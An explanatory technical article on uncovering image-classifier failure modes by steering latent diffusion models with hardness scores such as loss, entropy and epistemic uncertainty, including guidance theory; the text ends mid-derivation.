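# Finding a classifier's failure modes with images generated to be hard for it

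## Hard inputs, test sets and latent diffusion models

An image classifier is a trained model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "school bus" or "golden retriever". Developers judge it on a test set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training. Test sets contain few of the rare or awkward pictures that come up in use, so some researchers now generate them. They steer a generative model that can draw a known class toward images that one particular classifier gets wrong, then study those images to find out what the classifier has failed to learn. These errors are hard to interpret because they may come from a weakness in the classifier or from something odd about the generator.

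### What average accuracy leaves out

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object from ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 everyday classes, both upright and in odd rotations. Networks and people chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would give 50%. Five strong vision networks averaged 99.6% on the upright objects and 67.1% on the rotated ones. People with unlimited viewing time scored 98.9% on the rotated ones. The networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks.

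Part of that drop comes from how the researchers chose the pictures. They picked almost half of the rotated poses because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them. On the poses that EfficientNet had got right, the five networks still averaged only 80.0%. The rendering might also have caused errors, since synthetic objects on an empty background don't look like ImageNet photographs. But when the researchers tilted the same objects by only 10 degrees, every network scored above 91%, so most of the errors come from the rotation. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general vision-language model from Google, doesn't have this weakness and reached 97.7% on the rotated objects. But a self-driving car cannot run a model of that kind on every camera frame. Real-time systems have strict limits on model size and response time, as Hayden, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided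 Diffusion*.

Errors on partly hidden objects are harder to interpret, because hiding part of an object removes information and even a perfect classifier would lose some accuracy. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) therefore compared classifiers with people in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*. On real images, transformers (networks that compare all parts of an image with one another) did only modestly worse than people, whether up to half of the object was hidden or more. Accuracy dropped much more when objects were behind fences or leaves, especially for convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbouring patches.

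How hard an image is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a given classifier. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, laid stripes over 80 ImageNet photographs. People did worst when the stripes took their colour from the surrounding scene (85.5%, against 87.4% for black stripes). Classical convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black stripes. The difference for people is small, but the reversal is a good reason to use the classifier's own output to decide which images are hard.

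None of this need show up in a headline accuracy figure, for a simple arithmetical reason. Overall accuracy is a weighted mean,

$$A = \sum_k p_k\, a_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of test images of kind $k$ and $a_k$ is the accuracy on that kind. If upside-down vehicles make up 0.5% of a test set, a classifier that misses every one of them loses half a percentage point. Real shares can be far smaller. In Berkeley DeepDrive, a dataset of road scenes, Hayden and colleagues count one train for every 10,000 cars.

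One remedy is to break the errors down by type. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, had annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with typical pictures of its class and mark what differed, choosing from sixteen factors such as pose, lighting and occlusion. For each factor they computed an error ratio,

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1 - \text{overall accuracy}}.$$

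A vision transformer with 84% overall accuracy had error ratios between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual breed, for instance), so it got about a third of such images wrong, compared with 16% of all images. Occlusion is thus a failure mode of this classifier, meaning a describable kind of input on which it errs more often than on others.

However, pose was one of the strengths, which seems to contradict the rotated stretcher example. The most likely explanation is that annotators marked pose for around 80% of the images, and a different pose in ImageNet usually means something like a dog lying down, rarely a bus on its roof. Sorting the errors in a test set can only reveal failures on the kinds of image it contains. Taking new photographs helps to reveal others. *SNAP* (2025) tested models on photographs of simple scenes taken under varied camera settings, and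 most lost 10 to 50% of accuracy relative to ImageNet, while only two held their level. But *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) argues that photographing enough objects in enough strange positions is impractical at the scale of modern training sets, which contain hundreds of millions of images. This is why there is interest in generating such images instead.

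### Three conditions for a useful failure

Suppose someone uses a generator to make an image of a school bus, and the classifier under test (the trained model whose weaknesses they are looking for) labels it "snowplough". This is a generated failure, meaning a generated image, not yet checked by anyone, for which the classifier's output differs from the intended class. It is useful only if the image is plausible, still shows a school bus, and is misclassified. A plausible, or in-distribution, image is one that could occur among the task's real inputs. The requirement that it still show a school bus is called label preservation.

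If a generated image is implausible, the classifier's error may come from a generator artefact, a property that the generator or the steering added and that real inputs lack. If an image meant to show a bus shows a snowplough instead, the classifier was right and the intended label is wrong. Both problems are common because they are easy ways to lower the correct-class probability, which is the probability the classifier gives to the class the image is meant to show. A search that only lowers this probability can succeed by removing the bus.

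Plausibility is a stricter requirement than recognisability. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task's own list. A picture of a car is not valid for a classifier of animals, although the classifier will still return an animal, whereas an ordinary square-root function would reject a negative number. They add that a valid input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog may look absurd and still be recognisably a dog. A valid image can therefore be out of distribution, and people's agreement on its label is not enough to show that it is plausible.

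### Adversarial perturbations and the manifold argument

Most research on fooling classifiers concerns something else. An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to the pixels of an existing photograph, often too small to notice, that flips the classifier's answer. The attacker starts from an image $x$ with label $y$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible while no pixel moves by more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

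$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The result shows the right class and looks like a photograph, but a camera would almost never produce that exact pattern of changes. Riccio and Tonella judge such images more relevant to security testing than to testing how a system works in normal use. In contrast, an image of a bus on its side shows something that does happen on roads, even though it differs from an image of an upright bus in nearly every pixel.

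Researchers usually make this distinction precise with geometry. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. Images that a camera could produce fill a thin, curved region of the space of all such lists, and this region is called the manifold of natural images. Moving along the manifold changes things like viewpoint, lighting or shape, while moving off it adds patterns that no scene would cause.

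Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. They built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated by a known rule, so they knew the manifold exactly. When they projected each adversarial example to the nearest point on the manifold, they almost always recovered the original test image, which means the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

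Then they searched on the manifold. They encoded an image as a short latent code $z$, changed the code by a small $\zeta$, decoded the result and kept the changes that raised the classifier's loss:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta.$$

The search found changes that people can describe, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. Stutz and colleagues' definition also requires the label to be preserved, meaning that the original class must remain the most probable one under the true distribution of the data. Such images have a non-zero probability of occurring as real data, so they call errors on them "merely generalization errors", of the same sort as errors on a test set. Consistent with this, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold search fell together as they increased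 the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, while ordinary perturbations succeeded about as often as before.

If the argument holds, then when a generator stays on the manifold and keeps the class, every wrong answer is evidence about the classifier. The argument is uncertain, because the researchers knew the true manifold only for the synthetic letters and approximated it elsewhere with small generative models. The link with test error was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and most of the on-manifold faces for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, were not very realistic. A single on-manifold failure also gives no estimate of how often real inputs will cause the same mistake, because a search looks for the worst points, whereas test error averages over the data as they come.

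### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

The generator in most recent work is a latent diffusion model, which turns noise into a compressed image code step by step and then decodes the code into pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, and the Stable Diffusion models use it.

A latent diffusion model first uses an encoder $E$ to compress an image $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers $z_0 = E(x)$. A decoder $D$ maps the grid back to pixels. With a downsampling factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. Compression loses little that people can perceive, because most of the data in an image describes detail too fine for them to notice. The later steps run much faster on the smaller grid.

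For training, the developers add noise to these codes. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write the noisy code at step $t$ as

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise. (They use $x$ for the image itself. The formulas are the same for a latent code.) The number $\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as $t$ grows, so the last code is practically pure noise. Readers who compare papers should know that $\alpha_t$ here is cumulative, while some authors use the same letter for the factor of a single step.

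A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ then learns to predict the noise. It receives $z_t$, the step $t$ and a description $y$ of the image, and training minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the noise that the developers actually added:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y)\big\|^2.$$

Anyone who can predict the noise can also subtract it. Solving the noising formula for $z_0$ gives

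$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y).$$

Decoding this into pixels gives the clean-image estimate $D(\hat z_0)$, the model's prediction of the finished image from a partly denoised state. The estimate is important for testing classifiers because a classifier trained on clean photographs can process it, but was not trained on noisy latent codes. Early in denoising, the estimate is vague because very different pictures could have produced the same noisy code, and training on squared error favours their average. Dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ also magnifies errors in the predicted noise, which become about ten times as large in the estimate when $\alpha_t = 0.01$.

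Generation runs the process backwards from random noise. The DDIM sampler (the initials of the paper's title) computes each next code as

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t.$$

The first term is the estimated clean code, the middle term puts back a reduced amount of the predicted noise, and the last adds fresh noise $\epsilon_t$ scaled by $\sigma_t$. For example, if one number in the code is 1.0 at a step where $\alpha_t = 0.25$, and the network predicts noise of 0.6, the clean estimate is $(1.0 - 0.866 \times 0.6)/0.5 \approx 0.96$. With $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.36$ and $\sigma_t = 0$, the next value is $0.6 \times 0.96 + 0.8 \times 0.6 \approx 1.06$, which contains a little more image and a little less noise.

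With $\sigma_t = 0$ at every step, sampling is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. A tester can therefore generate two images from the same noise, one with steering and one without, and attribute the difference to the steering. The sampler can also skip most of the steps used in training, which Song and colleagues found made generation 10 to 50 times faster. After the last step, the decoder turns $z_0$ into the finished image in one pass.

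The text prompt enters through the noise-predicting network. A text encoder turns "a photo of a school bus" into a list of vectors, and in several layers of the network each position in the image computes how relevant each vector is to it and takes in a weighted mix of them. This mechanism is called cross-attention. On its own it often follows the prompt too loosely, so nearly all systems add classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) describe in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the description at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a description $c$ and without one. At each sampling step they combine the two predictions and exaggerate the difference:

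$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t).$$

Software usually lets users set the guidance scale $s = 1+w$, often with a default of 7.5. This scale is separate from the guidance weight, which multiplies the score that steers an image toward the classifier's mistakes.

An older technique used the gradient of a separate classifier to push the image toward a class, and Ho and Salimans note that this can be read as an adversarial attack on that classifier. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the classifier-free version gives better pictures because a classifier may predict the label while ignoring most of an image, whereas a model of the images themselves has to account for all of their structure. Stronger guidance makes samples cleaner but less diverse, so it probably produces fewer of the odd views that a tester hopes to find.

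### From sorting errors to steering text-to-image models

The simplest way to search for failures is to look through existing data. *ImageNet-X* sorted the errors on a test set by factor, and Hendrycks and colleagues built the ImageNet-A benchmark by filtering a large pool of real photographs for ones that a classifier got wrong. Because the photographs are real, generator artefacts can't have caused the errors. But filtering finds hard cases only if the pool already contains them, and the tester can't control what kind of failure it finds, an objection that *SD-NAE* raises.

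Computer graphics offers more control, and researchers were using it before either of those projects appeared. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought 3D models of 30 traffic-related objects and varied their position and rotation. Inception-v3, which has 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet, correctly labelled 83% of renders showing the objects in common views. Across randomly sampled poses, it labelled the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time. Many of those poses are rarely photographed, but the researchers also found real photographs of overturned vehicles that the network misclassified. The approach needs a good 3D model of every object, which limits it to a few classes.

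Learned generators removed that need. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses images into a latent space with a simple, roughly normal distribution and learns to decode them again. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real images. With either one, a tester can search the small latent space instead of the pixels. Sinvad, as Riccio and Tonella describe it, adds a random value to one element of the latent vector and uses the classifier's output probabilities to guide the search toward errors. *Defuse*, from 2021, trains a generative model on the classifier's own training set, then samples near a correctly classified image to find neighbours that the classifier gets wrong. People label these neighbours, and the classifier is trained on them. The main weakness is that a generator trained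 on the same images as the classifier will seldom produce a view that those images lack.

Text-to-image diffusion models changed this, because they learn from internet-scale image collections and can generate almost any class from its name. In 2023 *SD-NAE* searched for failures by altering the numerical representation of the class word in a Stable Diffusion prompt. Hayden and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and steered the denoising steps with a signal from the classifier. Their steered images often show objects from extreme angles, partly hidden or cut off by the frame. Much the same conditions cause errors on real photographs and rendered objects. However, a large generator also has biases from training data that the tester has never inspected, and some of the images in the *SD-NAE* experiments were absurd.

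## Choosing a score for how hard an image is

A tester needs a hardness score to steer a generator toward a classifier's mistakes. The score is a number computed from the classifier's output that rises as an image gets harder to classify. At each denoising step, the steering changes the image code in the direction that raises the score. The choice of score therefore affects which failures a search can find and how strongly the steering works against the intended label.

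Hayden and colleagues distinguish rare images from hard ones, which people often conflate by calling both unusual. An image is rare if it resembles few images in the training set, regardless of the classifier, and hard if it is disproportionately difficult for a particular classifier. A classifier may correctly label a pink school bus even though its training set contained none, yet keep confusing two dog breeds that each have hundreds of training photographs. Failure modes concern hardness, and rarity is only a clue about where to look for them.

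### Loss, margin and entropy

The most direct score is the classifier's loss on the intended class,

$$L = -\log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the correct-class probability. Training lowers this number, and steering raises it again. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, used it as one of several scores for guiding a diffusion model.

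Loss does not show whether the classifier's answer is wrong. If $p_y = 0.4$, the answer is right when two other classes get 0.3 each and wrong when a single rival gets 0.6. The margin between the intended class and its strongest rival makes this distinction:

$$m = p_y - \max_{j \ne y} p_j.$$

This score is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong, so a tester tries to lower it. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) did this in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, using a search that stops at the first negative value. Many images found this way are probably only just misclassified.

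Entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability, without reference to the intended class:

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

With $C$ classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\log C$, when all classes are equally likely. The table shows the three scores for a picture of a bus, with loss and entropy in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Probability of bus, snowplough, tractor | Loss | Margin | Entropy |
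|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.01 | 1.10 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.97 | 0.11 |

Entropy is the same for the confident right answer and the confident wrong one. Steering by entropy moves an image toward the middle row. If the classifier then becomes confident in "snowplough", entropy falls, and the steering pushes the image back.

High entropy can also be the correct response. If a bus is so far away in fog that nobody could tell it from a lorry, a good classifier should divide its probability between the two. A tester who looks only at entropy can't distinguish this case from one where the picture is clear and the classifier has failed to learn something.

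### Energy and unfamiliar images

A classifier first computes a raw number for each class, called a logit. It then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities. The division discards their overall level, so logits of (8, 3, 3) and (5, 0, 0) give identical probabilities. Energy keeps that information:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T},$$

where $f_j$ is the logit for class $j$ and $T$ is a temperature, often set to 1. The two sets of logits above have energies of about −8.01 and −5.01. Higher energy, meaning a less negative number, suggests a less familiar input.

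*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares a familiar image with one from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs outside the classifier's task. The classifier's top probability was 1.0 for the first image and 0.99 for the second, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Energy can therefore flag an unfamiliar image even when the classifier is confident. However, the classifier may still label that image correctly. Researchers also adopted energy to detect inputs from outside a task, so a generator steered to raise it may well drift toward implausible pictures, and the formula does not prevent this.

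### Epistemic uncertainty and the Epistemic Head

The foggy bus shows aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much training data the classifier has, because the image doesn't contain enough information to identify the object. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training, and more data would reduce it. One way to tell them apart is to train several models on the same data and compare their outputs. In the two extremes that *JUCAL* (2026) describes, the uncertainty is aleatoric if every model spreads its probability evenly, and epistemic if each model is confident in a different class.

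The usual formula, as the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives it, subtracts the models' average entropy from the entropy of their average prediction:

$$\text{epistemic} = \underbrace{H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big)}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}},$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ out of $K$.

Suppose there are three models and three classes, and each model gives all its probability to a different class. The average prediction is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), with entropy $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ nats. Each model's own entropy is 0, so the epistemic score is 1.10. If all three models instead predict (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), each model's entropy equals the entropy of the average, so the score is 0. The score is also 0 if all three are certain of the same class, whether or not that class is correct.

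Calculating this score during image generation takes a lot of compute. An ensemble, a group of separately trained models, typically has three to five members, and the tester needs gradients through all of them. Monte Carlo dropout instead often takes 50 or more passes through one network with random parts switched off.

Hayden and colleagues reduce the cost with what they call an Epistemic Head. A classifier consists of a large backbone, which turns the image into a list of features, and a small output layer, or head, which turns the features into class scores. They add $K$ copies of the output layer and train them with an oracle loss. For each training image, this loss updates only the copy that did best on it:

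$$L_{\text{oracle}} = \min_k L(p_k, y).$$

The copies start from different weights and train on different images, so they disagree on inputs where the training data don't determine the answer. A stop-gradient prevents their training from updating the backbone, so the original classifier's weights and predictions don't change. This is essential if it is the classifier under test.

The additions increased the parameter count by less than 5% in all the experiments. On Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, training on the resulting images worked best with five copies. The researchers suggest that more copies did worse because, with $K$ copies, each one learns from only about $1/K$ of the examples.

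All the copies use the same features, which limits the design's usefulness for diagnosis. If the backbone discards whatever distinguishes a bus on its side from a snowplough, the copies may all agree on the wrong answer. They may also disagree about an image that the original output layer classifies correctly. A high score is therefore a reason to examine an image, but the tester still has to check the classifier's answer.

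Even full ensembles miss some epistemic uncertainty. Their members usually differ only in the randomness of training, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that they capture only the part caused by that randomness, although this appears to be the larger part. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), larger models had lower epistemic scores, although the researchers expected higher ones. It is therefore safer to use such a score to rank images for one classifier than to compare classifiers.

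### Confident mistakes and learned shortcuts

Confident errors are often the most informative. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls them "unknown unknowns" and notes that methods based on a model's uncertainty cannot discover them. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives the example of a classifier that confidently labels light-furred dogs as cats. This error suggests that the classifier relies on fur colour, whereas an even split between "dog" and "cat" would give much less evidence of the cause.

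A classifier that relies on fur colour is using a shortcut, a feature that accompanies a class in the training data but does not define it. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a shortcut is enough to fit most training images correctly and confidently, so the loss on those images levels off and leaves little gradient for learning the features that do define the class. When the shortcut later points to the wrong class, the classifier may be just as confident as before.

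Epistemic uncertainty can reveal some shortcuts. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) sorted the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes and trained ensembles of three networks. In some versions, the colour of the whole image revealed the class. They tested the ensembles on ordinary zeros, which belonged to none of the classes. When the colour cue was strong enough, the networks gave conflicting answers with nearly full confidence, and the epistemic score came close to its maximum. Without the cue, the scores varied widely from image to image, even though the zeros were just as unfamiliar.

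But the method depends on the networks reacting differently. When the cue was a single coloured pixel present in every training image, the networks began to agree again as training continued. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the networks may not conflict at all if they all learn the same shortcut. Output layers that share a backbone seem especially prone to this.

A loss score does not have this problem, because it is highest when the classifier is confidently wrong. But it pushes the image harder away from its label. The prompt moves the image toward features the generator associates with a bus, while the loss moves it away from features the classifier associates with a bus. If both models rely on the same features, the image may no longer show a bus.

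The derivative of the loss with respect to the intended class's logit is $p_y - 1$, so its size grows from 0.02 when $p_y = 0.98$ to 0.99 when $p_y = 0.01$. The gradient at the logits therefore keeps growing after the classifier has changed its answer, so images from a loss-guided search need especially careful label checks. The gradient of entropy, by contrast, vanishes when the probabilities are equal.

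A few confident errors don't prove that there is a shortcut, because a classifier that is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence should still make some. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) compares the errors found with the number that the confidences predict:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{number of errors}}{\sum_i (1 - \hat p_i)},$$

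where $\hat p_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$. Two hundred answers at 99% confidence should include about two errors, so ten errors give a ratio of 5. Steering inflates the ratio by seeking out errors, which makes it more useful for a follow-up test on real photographs.

A second classifier offers another way to catch confident mistakes. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, steer a generator by the difference between two classifiers' probabilities for the same class. If $f$ is the classifier under test and $g$ is the other, the score is

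$$d = p_g(y \mid x) - p_f(y \mid x).$$

The score is high when $g$ recognises the intended class and $f$ does not, however confident $f$ is in its answer. It misses errors that $f$ and $g$ share. It also does not show which classifier is wrong, and in one reported example, an empty wine glass, both were wrong.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Hayden and colleagues tested how well four scores identify rare or hard photographs in ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have over a thousand training images and others as few as five. They counted a validation image as rare if it came from a small class and as hard if the classifier got it wrong. They compared the scores by average precision, which is high when the rare or hard images rank near the top. The Epistemic Head did better than entropy, energy and an ensemble of independently trained models.

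Defining rarity by class leaves out rare views of common classes, such as an overturned bus. A score that ranks real photographs well may still work poorly for guiding a generator, because the generator can raise the score through changes that never occur in real photographs.

The choice of score made little difference to the accuracy of classifiers trained on the generated images. Across four datasets, average accuracy was 81.5% with energy, 81.7% with entropy and 82.4% with the Epistemic Head, compared with 59.9% for images from unsteered Stable Diffusion. On ImageNet-LT, the results for the three scores were within 0.2 points of one another.

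The researchers report in the supplement that total uncertainty, the first term of the epistemic formula, worked slightly better as the guidance signal, and that they used it in their main runs. In the three-class example, total uncertainty is 1.10 both when the heads contradict one another and when each spreads its probability evenly. The results labelled "Epistemic" therefore come from the entropy of an averaged prediction, which is close to the ordinary entropy score, and don't show how much a tester gains by separating out the epistemic part. The researchers suggest that total uncertainty helped because several of their datasets require fine distinctions, which benefit from extra images near the boundaries between classes.

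The choice between entropy and loss mattered more in experiments by Askari-Hemmat and colleagues. On ImageNet-LT, adding images guided by entropy gave 64.7% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for loss and 58.9% for images made without feedback from the classifier. On NICO++, which shows objects in different surroundings, accuracy on the worst group was 49.2% with entropy and 45.6% with loss. Loss guidance may have done worse because it produced more images that no longer showed the intended class, but the accuracy figures are not enough to confirm this.

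All of these comparisons measure how useful the images are for training, which is different from how useful they are for diagnosing failures. A few images that expose a shortcut could be valuable for diagnosis even if training on them barely changes average accuracy. A sensible approach would be to search first with an uncertainty score, and then again with loss or margin to look for confident mistakes.

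### Why another model's score is a poor substitute

The score can come from a large general model instead of the classifier under test, but the two may have different weaknesses. The general model is usually CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions and can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. An earlier method called GIF looked for images on which CLIP's classification had high entropy.

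Hayden and colleagues checked this on Flowers, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. Their classifier and CLIP had similar overall accuracy, at 74.1% and 71.2%, but the two models' accuracy on individual classes differed by an average of about 33 percentage points. Overall accuracy can hide such differences because a model that scores 90% and 50% on two classes has the same average as one that scores 50% and 90%.

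Chance accounts for some of the difference, since the Flowers validation set has only about 16 images per class. But if both models had a true accuracy of 73% in every class and made independent errors, the expected average difference would be only about 12 points. Most of the difference is therefore probably real, and a search guided by CLIP would often target flowers that the classifier already recognises.

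Even an earlier version of the same classifier can be a poor substitute for the one being tested. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) generated images of school buses that gave a classifier high prediction entropy at several points in its training. The early images often had odd colours or were nearly grey, while later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. Someone testing a deployed classifier should therefore compute the score with its exact weights.

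## Steering the diffusion sampler with the classifier's gradient

Hayden and colleagues observed that, without steering, a latent diffusion model tends to generate typical, well-posed views of the class named in the prompt. A tester can choose a hardness score and use its gradient to push each denoising step toward harder images. It is difficult to do this while keeping the images close to what the model would normally produce.

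### The reweighted distribution

Theoretical work on guidance usually starts from an ideal target. Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the distribution of images that the generator produces for the prompt $c$, and let $h(x)$ be the hardness score of an image $x$. The target multiplies each image's probability by a factor that grows with its score:

$$p_w(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x \mid c)\, e^{\,w\,h(x)},$$

where $w$ is the guidance weight and the symbol $\propto$ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. With $w = 0$ the generator's output stays as it was. An image that the generator could never produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

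The exponential form has a justification. As Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) show in *Are we really tilting?*, this target is the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[h(x)] - \frac{1}{w}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far $q$ departs from the generator's normal output $p$. No other distribution that departs equally far from $p$ has a higher average score. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a large weight can narrow the output to a few kinds of image or exploit flaws in the score, while a small weight has little effect.

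For example, suppose the score is the loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the correct-class probability. The factor $e^{w h(x)}$ then equals $p_y^{-w}$. Suppose also that 95% of the generator's school buses are easy, with a correct-class probability of 0.9, and 5% are hard, with a probability of 0.1. At $w = 1$ each easy image gets a factor of $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ and each hard image a factor of 10, so the share of hard images rises to

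$$\frac{0.05 \times 10}{0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 1.11} \approx 0.32.$$

At $w = 2$ the factors are 1.23 and 100, and the hard share is about 81%.

By the same arithmetic, a loss score can favour images that don't match their label. Suppose one image in a thousand doesn't show a bus, and the classifier rightly gives "bus" a probability of 0.001 for it. These images get a factor of 1,000 at $w = 1$ and make up about 39% of the target. At $w = 2$ they make up more than 99%. Even a perfect sampler would then return almost only mislabelled images, so staying close to the generator's output doesn't guarantee that images match their label.

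### Why practical guidance misses the target

The score applies to finished images, but the steering has to act on half-denoised codes. To reach the target exactly, the sampler would need to add a correction proportional to

$$\nabla_{z_t} \log \mathbb{E}\big[\,e^{\,w\,h(x_0)} \mid z_t\,\big]$$

at each step, where the average covers all the finished images $x_0$ that the noisy code $z_t$ could still become. Estimating it means completing many images from every intermediate code. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) notes that estimates from a limited number of completions are biased, and that they can vary widely because a few rare images with high scores dominate the average. The existing approximations typically require costly gradients or extra simulated completions, according to *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026).

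As a shortcut, the methods in this section score only the clean-image estimate, which is the finished picture that the model predicts from the current code, and follow the gradient of that score. *REPA-G* (2026) states that classifier guidance in general does not exactly target the reweighted distribution.

The bus example shows how the shortcut can miss hard images. Suppose a noisy code has a 95% chance of becoming an easy bus and a 5% chance of becoming a hard one. At $w = 1$, the hard completions contribute about a third of the average in the exact correction. But the clean-image estimate is close to an average of all the completions, so it probably looks like an easy bus. Following its gradient makes that bus slightly harder, but may do little to turn it into one of the hard buses.

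Dandapanthula and Boffi worked out the size of the error in a case simple enough to solve by hand. The generator produces numbers from a normal distribution, and the score falls with the squared distance from a chosen best point. They replaced the exact average with a single random completion. (In this simple case, scoring the average completion gives the same correction.) With a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, their formulas give the following results:

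| | Exact target | Single-completion guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the mean toward the best point | 67% of the way | 108% of the way |
| Variance that remains | 33% | 14% |

The practical version overshoots the best point and crowds the samples together. Using more completions helps very slowly, because with $k$ completions the distribution moves at most about $\sqrt{\log k}$ away from the single-completion one.

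They saw similar behaviour in FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. When they rewarded brightness inside a circle at the top right of the picture, ordinary guidance removed the welder described in the prompt because the figure darkened that area. A search for bus images that are hard to classify could remove the bus in the same way. They addressed this with reward damping, which keeps the weight low early on, when the finished image is still uncertain, and raises it later. This kept the welder in the picture.

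Damping cannot make guidance move samples between separate groups of images. Dandapanthula and Boffi considered two equally common groups far apart, with a constant low score on one and a constant high score on the other. When the difference in scores is large, the exact target puts nearly all the probability on the higher-scoring group. Gradient guidance leaves the split at 50–50 with any finite number of completions, because a constant score has zero gradient. Generating $n$ images and keeping the one with the highest score reaches the higher-scoring group with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, or about 97% for five images.

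A classifier's score is rarely constant over large regions, so real cases should be less extreme. Still, the 32% and 81% figures describe the target, and a steered generator may produce a very different share of hard images. If overturned buses are a separate group that the sampler rarely reaches by chance, the gradient may never lead it there.

### Classifier guidance and its two obstacles

The technique began as a way to make better pictures of a chosen class. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained a classifier to recognise the class of noisy images and used its gradient during sampling. Their method relies on a link between noise prediction and probability. If $x_t$ is a noisy image, the direction in which its probability rises fastest is approximately

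$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the corresponding direction for images of class $y$ is this one plus $\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$, which a classifier can supply. Converting the sum back into a noise prediction gives

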